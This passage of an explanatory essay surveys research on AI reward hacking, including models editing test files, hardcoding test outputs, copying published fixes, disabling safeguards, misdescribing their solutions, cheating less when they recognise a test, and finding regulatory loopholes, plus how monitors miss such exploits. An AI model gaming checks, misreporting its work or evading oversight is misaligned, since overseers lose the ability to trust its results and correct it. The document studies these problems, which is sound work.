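Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, to test whether the late copy had simply absorbed the documents better. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set those other authorities against one another. A general improvement in learning from documents is therefore an unlikely explanation, but all of this evidence comes from a single training run, without safety training.

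Training that selects for particular exploits may itself make models pay attention to graders. The same researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and a version of it that had learned to cheat by editing test files when trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On a simple choice of coding style, the invented documents about the grader, which never mentioned the exploit, shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the same kind of training raised the shift only from 2 to 15 points.

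More recent models show signs of this too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, in which researchers found internal activity that distinguished easily hacked tasks from others. When they suppressed the activity that represented the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence than written reasoning because it shows that the representation helped produce the score.

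Deliberate gaming and selection are hard to separate in AI because training can itself select for deliberate gaming. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever internal patterns lead to rewarded behaviour, regardless of motive. A model that wants reward, one that wants something else and needs good scores to get it, and one with a mix of useful habits could all score equally well. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that this account leaves out how reflection might change an AI's motivations.

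Whatever its motive, a model that thinks about what the tests check can find an exploit without relying on chance. If reasoning raised the share of attempts that tried the exploit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the ordinary policy gradient would take less than a ninetieth as long to make it appear in most attempts.

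## Language models trained on human rules

The models that cheated in those experiments mostly gamed maths judges and coding tests. Liu and colleagues came closer to the human case by training language models on rules written for people. Their experiment, SocioHack, used 72 simulated rule systems and involved no real agency or market.

### Regulations without their repairs

For 32 of the systems, the researchers took real rules with well-documented loopholes, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy, drug patents and airline tickets. They deleted the amendments that later closed the loopholes and kept those amendments as an answer key. If a model proposed a plan that a deleted amendment would have stopped, it had rediscovered the loophole.

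They built another 20 systems around planted loopholes of ten known types, such as reporting a figure just under a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 drafted these systems and people checked them. GPT-5.1 then produced the last 20 systems by rewriting each of these as an invented world, such as a magical academy, with the same underlying logic.

The main model in training, Qwen3-30B, received the rules and a list of what would earn or lose points. In a social media system, for example, it gained points for views, lost 10 if the platform removed its content and lost 100 if the platform suspended its account. It then wrote a plan for scoring as many points as possible, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the results of following the plan and added up the points.

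The training program turned these points into a reward. A plan that broke a stated rule got 0. Any other plan got 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six plans in that round. Whenever a plan succeeded through a loophole, the researchers' software added a rule against that loophole to the next round's instructions. After ten rounds the model had written 60 plans for each system.

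### What training added

The researchers compared training with three kinds of search that left the model unchanged. Each method had 60 attempts. The table shows the share of the deleted or planted amendments that each method's plans matched.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans written at once | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated attempts, with new rules after each round | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
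| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Training | 61.25% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

The trained model found the most loopholes in the real regulations, and 91 per cent of its plans matched a real amendment, compared with 79 to 84 per cent for the other methods. But the untrained model found more than half of the loopholes just by writing 60 plans. The published percentages are consistent with ten amendments per regulation, or 320 in all. If that is right, the trained model found 196 and the best untrained search found 172. Training therefore mostly strengthened an ability the model already had.

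Whether the model refused depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the researchers told it to hack the system and find a loophole, it often refused. When they asked for a high score, it almost never refused, but its plans exploited loopholes anyway. The researchers later showed the model its own exploits, and it recognised only 37 per cent of them as exploitative. If refusals are the nearest thing a model has to the moral cost in the adoption formula, that cost was attached to the word "hack" rather than to exploiting loopholes.

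### Why bigger penalties did little

The researchers also multiplied every penalty in the real regulations by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes by the end.

Larger fines should work better than that on people. In the earlier evasion example, a taxpayer expects to gain 10 cents from each dollar she hides. If the penalty were 20 times as large, she would expect to lose $3.70 on each and would stop.

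The taxpayer stops because she might be caught hiding the money. In SocioHack, a plan lost points only if it led to an event on the penalty list, such as a suspended account. Suppose one exploit earns 300 points but loses 100 because the account is suspended, while a subtler one earns 150 and triggers no penalty. The first scores higher with ordinary penalties, but if penalties are 20 times as large, it scores −1,700 and training favours the subtler one. In the adoption formula, the expected penalty is q·P, so raising P does nothing to discourage an exploit for which q is zero.

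The reward also weakened the effect of the penalties, because it depended on rank. A plan that came last got the same reward whether it had lost 200 points or 20,000, and it still got at least 0.5 as long as it broke no stated rule. A reward that subtracted the raw penalty would have discouraged the first exploit more, but would not have affected the second.

A higher chance of detection works differently because it can add risk to exploits that had carried almost none, as it did for the Norwegians who declared their foreign accounts. The equivalent in SocioHack would be a simulator that detected when a plan defeated a rule's purpose, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

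### A hundred rounds of repairs

The rules added after each round came closer to raising q, because a plan that broke one of them got no reward. To see whether these rules would eventually stop the exploits, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the real systems. The number of distinct loopholes kept growing and reached between 12 and 65 per system. Later plans often reused an earlier exploit's mechanism but described it in language that fitted the new rules.

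The repairs had some effect. All five systems reached their highest score by about round 50, two of them by the second round. In four of the systems, no plan in the last round passed the checks. The exploits became more numerous and harder to recognise, but they scored lower.

Many of the added rules were also poor because they banned the visible feature that had earned points but left the underlying mechanism alone. Human lawmakers make this mistake too, but *can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong responding to the experiment, points out that many countries also have general anti-avoidance rules. These let a court cancel the tax saving from an arrangement even if no specific rule forbids it. SocioHack had no equivalent rule.

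The essay also argues that this defence is weaker when odd arrangements are common, because courts apply such broad standards case by case. If AI lets many people invent plausible workarounds, they can go on using them while judges consider each one on its merits.

### Did larger models find more?

Liu and colleagues repeated the training on the real regulations with four other models. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

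| Model | Amendments matched |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 51.6% |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion active at a time | 46.9% |
| Gemma 4, smaller version, about 5 billion active at a time | 46.3% |

The two Qwen3.5 models' scores differ by about one amendment in 320, and the two Gemma models' scores by about two. A model's family mattered more than its size. The main model scored about ten points higher than any of these, but it comes from another family, so its size may not be the reason.

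This is weak evidence for or against the scaling argument. All five models are small by 2026 standards. The researchers did not test the strongest commercial models, and they say their results do not establish a scaling law. For the four extra models, they published only the scores after training, so readers cannot tell whether training helped some more than others. The answer key contains only loopholes that somebody noticed and closed, so a stronger model would get no credit for finding subtler ones, which is another form of detection bias.

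### Automated judges and famous loopholes

Gemini simulated the plans' consequences and also judged whether each plan matched an amendment. Its judgements agreed with people's on 93 of 100 pairs of plans and amendments. The two people who first labelled the pairs agreed with each other on only 83, so whether a plan matches an amendment is sometimes unclear. One airline plan combined several tactics and matched nine of the ten amendments for that system, so a long plan that covers many tactics can score well without containing nine separate discoveries.

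The simulator was less reliable when a plan involved actions it had to interpret. Both human reviewers accepted its interpretation in 74 per cent of 46 such cases. During training, the model could have learned to exploit these errors instead of the regulations. To check, the researchers showed the untrained model pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. The model was right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, and the researchers took this as evidence that it was not exploiting the simulator.

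That test offers limited reassurance, because selection can strengthen a habit that the simulator rewards even if the model cannot predict what the simulator will reward. The match with real amendments is better evidence, because a plan that only exploited a quirk of the simulator would be unlikely to resemble a loophole that regulators once had to close.

The model may also have remembered the loopholes, since they are public and its training text probably described many of them. In the drug patent system, its exploits led to new rules in roughly the order of the real reforms of 2003 and 2013, followed by restrictions that American legislators have proposed but not passed. This could be a sign of insight, or the model could have read the debate about these reforms and proposals.

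Memory would also explain why training beat every other method on the real regulations but not on the other two sets. Liu and colleagues' explanation, which could also be true, is that a system built around a planted loophole has few others, so every method soon runs out of loopholes to find.

Memory can't fully explain the results, though, since the model still found at least half of the planted loopholes in invented worlds. The best version of the model trained only on the real regulations also matched over 15 percentage points more of the amendments in each of the other two sets than a model trained directly on that set. Choosing the best version after the fact inflates the gain, but a gain that large suggests that training taught something more general than a list of old loopholes.

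### Asking models for loopholes directly

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, collected 36 known American tax schemes, most of them from a public list of arrangements that the IRS considers abusive. For each one, they gave two models the relevant law, a client's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new, because a thorough search found no record of it.

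If the models had memorised the schemes, they should have scored far higher. Memory may have helped little because the public descriptions leave out the practical details.

The models were much worse at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers changed one step in each scheme so that it could not work. Three stronger models that reason before answering each called between 12 and 20 of the 36 broken schemes legally arguable. An older model without that ability called 31 of them arguable.

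Tax schemes still have a fixed cost because models can't reliably check whether they work. Suppose a lawyer charging $1,000 an hour needs three hours to check each strategy. At o1-preview's success rate, a client would pay for a little over three checks to find one that works, or about $10,000, instead of the $50,000 in the earlier example. If a model could do the checking reliably, the cost would fall close to zero, and people with very little at stake could use such schemes.

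Scores were much lower on a harder test in *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025). The title comes from software security, where a zero-day is a flaw that the defenders do not yet know about. The paper's main example did not involve AI. In 2017 Australians realised that a clause in their constitution, in force since 1901, disqualified several sitting politicians who held a second citizenship. The deputy prime minister had to leave office, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

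The researchers had lawyers make small changes to real laws that looked harmless but broke something essential, such as narrowing a definition so that a ban no longer covered the conduct it was meant to stop. They asked six leading models to find the problem, and the models succeeded between 1.85 and 10 per cent of the time. The margin of error on the best score was 13.5 points, so the test can't rank the models or even rule out a true success rate of zero for the best one.

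SocioHack's scores are much higher partly because its task was easier. A model there had 60 attempts and got credit for matching any of several loopholes, whereas each of the lawyers' puzzles had one right answer. The models Sadler and Sherburn tested also date from mid-2025, so their study doesn't show how a late-2026 model would do.

Another approach uses language models only as translators. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a system that translates legal text into a formal language, so that planning software can search it for profitable sequences of actions. The search can be far more systematic than a language model's guesses, but the translation takes a lot of resources, and the search can't account for any nuance the translation loses.

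The newest results concern German law currently in force. *Legal exploits may emerge at scale* (Ringe and Folkerts, 2026), by the German group that Schneier quoted, examines regulations that ministries issue under powers granted by parliament. Germany's constitution requires each regulation to cite the statute that authorises it, and any provision that the cited statute does not cover is void. Using language models, the group found provisions that appear to fail this test. It published three examples, chosen because exploiting them should do no serious harm. Schneier, who forecast this kind of discovery in 2021, describes it as "still in its early stages".

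These are real discoveries, though a court could still disagree about any of them. Finding them took more patience than ingenuity, because it meant comparing each provision with the statutes its regulation cites. A competent lawyer could have found them all, but nobody had a reason to pay for checking so many regulations.

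## Whether stronger AI models exploit more

The search for void German regulations used models to find exploits, but most researchers who test AI models count how often the models game a task. Far fewer have tried to measure how subtle the gaming is or how many exploits a model could find, and SocioHack compared only five fairly small models.

Results differ on whether more capable models cheat more often, and Rogero called them "mixed" in the September 2026 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tests, more capable models generally cheated more, except for Anthropic's Claude models. The coding company Cursor found the same in its own tests, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *SpecBench* found the opposite.

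### Tasks with no honest solution

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built ImpossibleBench by changing common benchmarks so that no honest answer could pass. NIST, the American government's standards institute, notes that some leading models cheated on it in most cases. On ordinary tasks, a strong model might not cheat because it can succeed honestly. These tasks remove that possibility, as did the unsolvable puzzles given to Indian students.

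Newer Claude models have continued to hack less on tests of this kind. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, compared with 45 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions told the models not to hack, the rates fell to 20 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6.

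Models from different companies differ in much more than capability. To reduce this problem, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied four pairs of open models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In each pair, developers made the second model by giving the first more training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The researchers tested the models on eight tasks. In one, the model had to complete several assignments, but one assignment file was empty and the checking program accepted any answer in the right format. In another, the model was short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter, and only invalid sales could make up the difference.

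In all four pairs, the second model gamed the tasks more often than the first, by between 32 and 170 per cent. These are relative increases, so a rise from 10 to 27 per cent of attempts would count as 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent on the coding tasks and 43 per cent on the others.

Developers had trained these models largely on maths and coding problems. Gaming rose most on coding tasks, which is consistent with training having rewarded exploits there and the behaviour having carried over. Capability also mattered, because some of the models without this training made too little progress on the harder tasks to cheat at all. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training increases gaming, and weaker evidence that capability alone does.

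Making a model reason for longer can make it more capable without new training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all the models whose reasoning effort they could adjust gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the margins of error overlapped in three of six cases. Every model also gamed less with more reasoning on at least one task.

### Looking up the answer

Some coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so a model with internet access can copy the published fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain tested models for Cursor with and without access to the fixes. The table gives their scores on one benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, at the highest reasoning effort tested.

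| Model | Score with access | Score without access | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Among the Claude models, the drop grew with each version. This pattern does not hold across companies, since Composer had the lowest score without access but the second-largest drop.

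On a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 per cent with access and 73.0 per cent without. A second AI model read its attempts and judged that it had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of its successes, or about 55 per cent of all tasks. If the audit was right, Opus 4.8 could have solved roughly three quarters of the tasks where it retrieved the fix honestly, since its score fell only 14 points without access. It may have copied anyway because copying took less work.

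Copying a fix is not always gaming. A programmer at work should use a fix that already exists, but a test of bug-fixing skill no longer measures that skill if the model copies one.

METR paid people more for better scores on its tasks, but it knew of only one who had cheated in the way that models did. People also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

### What a smaller gap measures

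*SpecBench* has coding agents build 30 complete programs, from a small tool that reads data files to the core of an operating system. The agents can run visible tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests check whether the same features work together. Nearly all the models do very well on the visible tests, so the gap between visible and hidden scores depends mainly on the hidden ones.

In one case, an agent built a database program that passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. The program could join two tables or group the results, but not both in one query, because the agent had written each feature separately. The researchers did not regard this as deliberate reward hacking. In another case, an agent asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, stored the correct outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line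 table. This version passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier, genuine version had passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the search program kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Deliberate exploits like the table were rare. Failures to make features work together were much more common, especially among weaker models, so the smaller gap in stronger models is mostly evidence that they write better software. The gap can shrink even when gaming increases. For example, if exploits account for 1 point of a weak model's 40-point gap and 5 points of a strong model's 15-point gap, the strong model games five times as much even though its gap is less than half as large.

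The researchers also added visible tests that combined features, which should have closed the gap if it came only from gaming weak tests. The new tests cut the database gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points and several others barely changed. Some of these programs were probably just too hard for the agents.

A customer who trusts the visible tests is misled whether a bad program happens to pass them or exploits them. But the difference matters for the scaling argument, which is about exploits that improve with skill.

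The gap also grew by about 28 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. As models improve, developers are giving them bigger jobs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of software task that models can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. If the programs people request grew that fast, the gap on programs of a fixed size would have to shrink by about 28 points a year to keep the overall gap from growing.

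### Hacking when the task gets harder

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested whether models hack more when tasks are harder, using exploits the researchers had planted. Models played text games with access to a simulated set of files, one of which might contain the solution. Software recorded whenever a model used a planted exploit, so nobody had to judge whether it had cheated. The researchers made three puzzles harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most of the five models and three puzzles, hacking rose with difficulty. They ran each combination only ten times, so the individual rates are rough.

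This finding, which matches Thaman's, means a model can look more honest than it is. Suppose two models cheat on one in five of the tasks they can't solve and never on the others. The weaker model can't solve 60 per cent of the tasks in an old benchmark, so it cheats on 12 per cent of all the tasks. The stronger one can't solve 10 per cent, so it cheats on 2 per cent. On a new benchmark where the stronger model can't solve 60 per cent of the tasks, it also cheats on 12 per cent, although it is no more willing to cheat than before.

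Roth and colleagues also ran 12 models on 21 games and recorded how often each model won without hacking, a rough measure of honest ability. The correlation between this win rate and the hack rate was about 0.33, but it fell to about 0.08 without the weakest model, Gemma 4, which rarely hacked. GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won almost equally often without hacking, at 57 and 58 per cent, but GLM hacked in 26 per cent of runs and Claude in 10 per cent. The differences between developers' models were much larger than any effect of ability.

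### The newest models

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating also made the model's ability hard to measure. If METR counted cheating as failure, Sol could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time. If METR counted it as success, the figure was more than 270 hours. Anyone who plots gaming against capability therefore has to decide how to count cheating before measuring capability.

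Sol's successor, Astra, cheated less in most tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes very difficult hacking puzzles in which OpenAI had planted a shortcut outside the assigned target. Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. Astra solved only 1.3 per cent of the puzzles honestly, so honest success can't explain why it left the shortcut alone. OpenAI penalizes cheating in training but did not train Astra on this test, so Astra may have learned something like a scruple against cheating.

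OpenAI also reran 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a safeguard without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra also had fewer flags for minor misbehaviour, including fewer for reward hacking.

Astra did less well in simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute. It attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on one test is weak evidence about others.

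Anthropic's newest models show a similar decline. In November, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time on a new benchmark, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) mentioned a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

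### Cheating that graders miss

Random tax audits found little missing income among the richest Americans, partly because ordinary auditors could not follow their finances. Evaluators could likewise detect little cheating by AI models partly because they cannot follow what the models do.

METR tested its own detection methods in 2025. In one set of runs, a check of unusually high scores found three cases of reward hacking, and an AI monitor found four. Two cases were on both lists, so METR had found five in total. If the two methods missed cases independently, the expected total would be 3 × 4 ÷ 2, or six. The numbers are tiny, but the calculation resembles the one that tax researchers use to estimate what auditors miss. The estimate is probably too low, because a subtle exploit is likely to escape both methods.

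Exploits seem to be getting subtler, and Rogero reports that they now take more steps. In 2025, METR could usually spot cheating easily, because the models described what they were doing and their programs failed in obvious ways. The cases that a grader flagged for Fable 5.2 first looked to peralice like the grader's mistakes, but on closer inspection the model had misdescribed its own solutions. However, nobody has a scale for subtlety, and the most successful exploits go undetected, so they are missing from any collection of examples.

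A model can also behave better because it recognises a test, as a taxpayer might if she knew which of her returns the authorities would audit. In one of peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when peralice began the instructions with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task, and after a couple of days' work peralice tentatively thought that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

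Awareness of being tested is rising in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Astra's written reasoning showed it in 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's rerun coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Apollo Research also tested Astra, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model because of this awareness and the short testing time. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic studied internal activity and found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43 per cent of test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

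OpenAI has some evidence that Astra's improvement is real. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model wrote about being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. But Astra may have recognised some tests without writing that down. A stronger test would suppress the internal activity that represents being tested and then measure cheating again. If the rate stayed low, the model would probably be cheating less, whereas a jump would mean that the original rate had mostly measured the model's ability to recognise tests.

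Researchers could also examine a random sample of the runs that graders passed, just as the IRS learned more by auditing private companies directly. Suppose a grader flags 30 of an old model's 1,000 runs and 10 of a new model's 1,000. Experts then study 100 unflagged runs from each model and find cheating in 1 of the old model's runs and 4 of the new model's. Scaling up these results and adding the flagged runs gives about 40 cases for the old model and 50 for the new, so estimated cheating has risen even though flags fell by two thirds. A real comparison would need far larger samples, because one extra case among 100 runs could be chance.

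The experts would also need to recognise exploits. METR warned in 2025 that telling a clever solution from a hack can take specialist knowledge and careful reading of the code, and that reviewers may lose confidence in their judgement as models improve. Later failures would give a check that doesn't depend on reviewers, as loan defaults did for German banks. If a new model's graders report half as much cheating but its approved programs break just as often in use, either the cheating has become harder to see or the programs are failing for other reasons. Researchers would have to trace individual failures back to the code to tell which.
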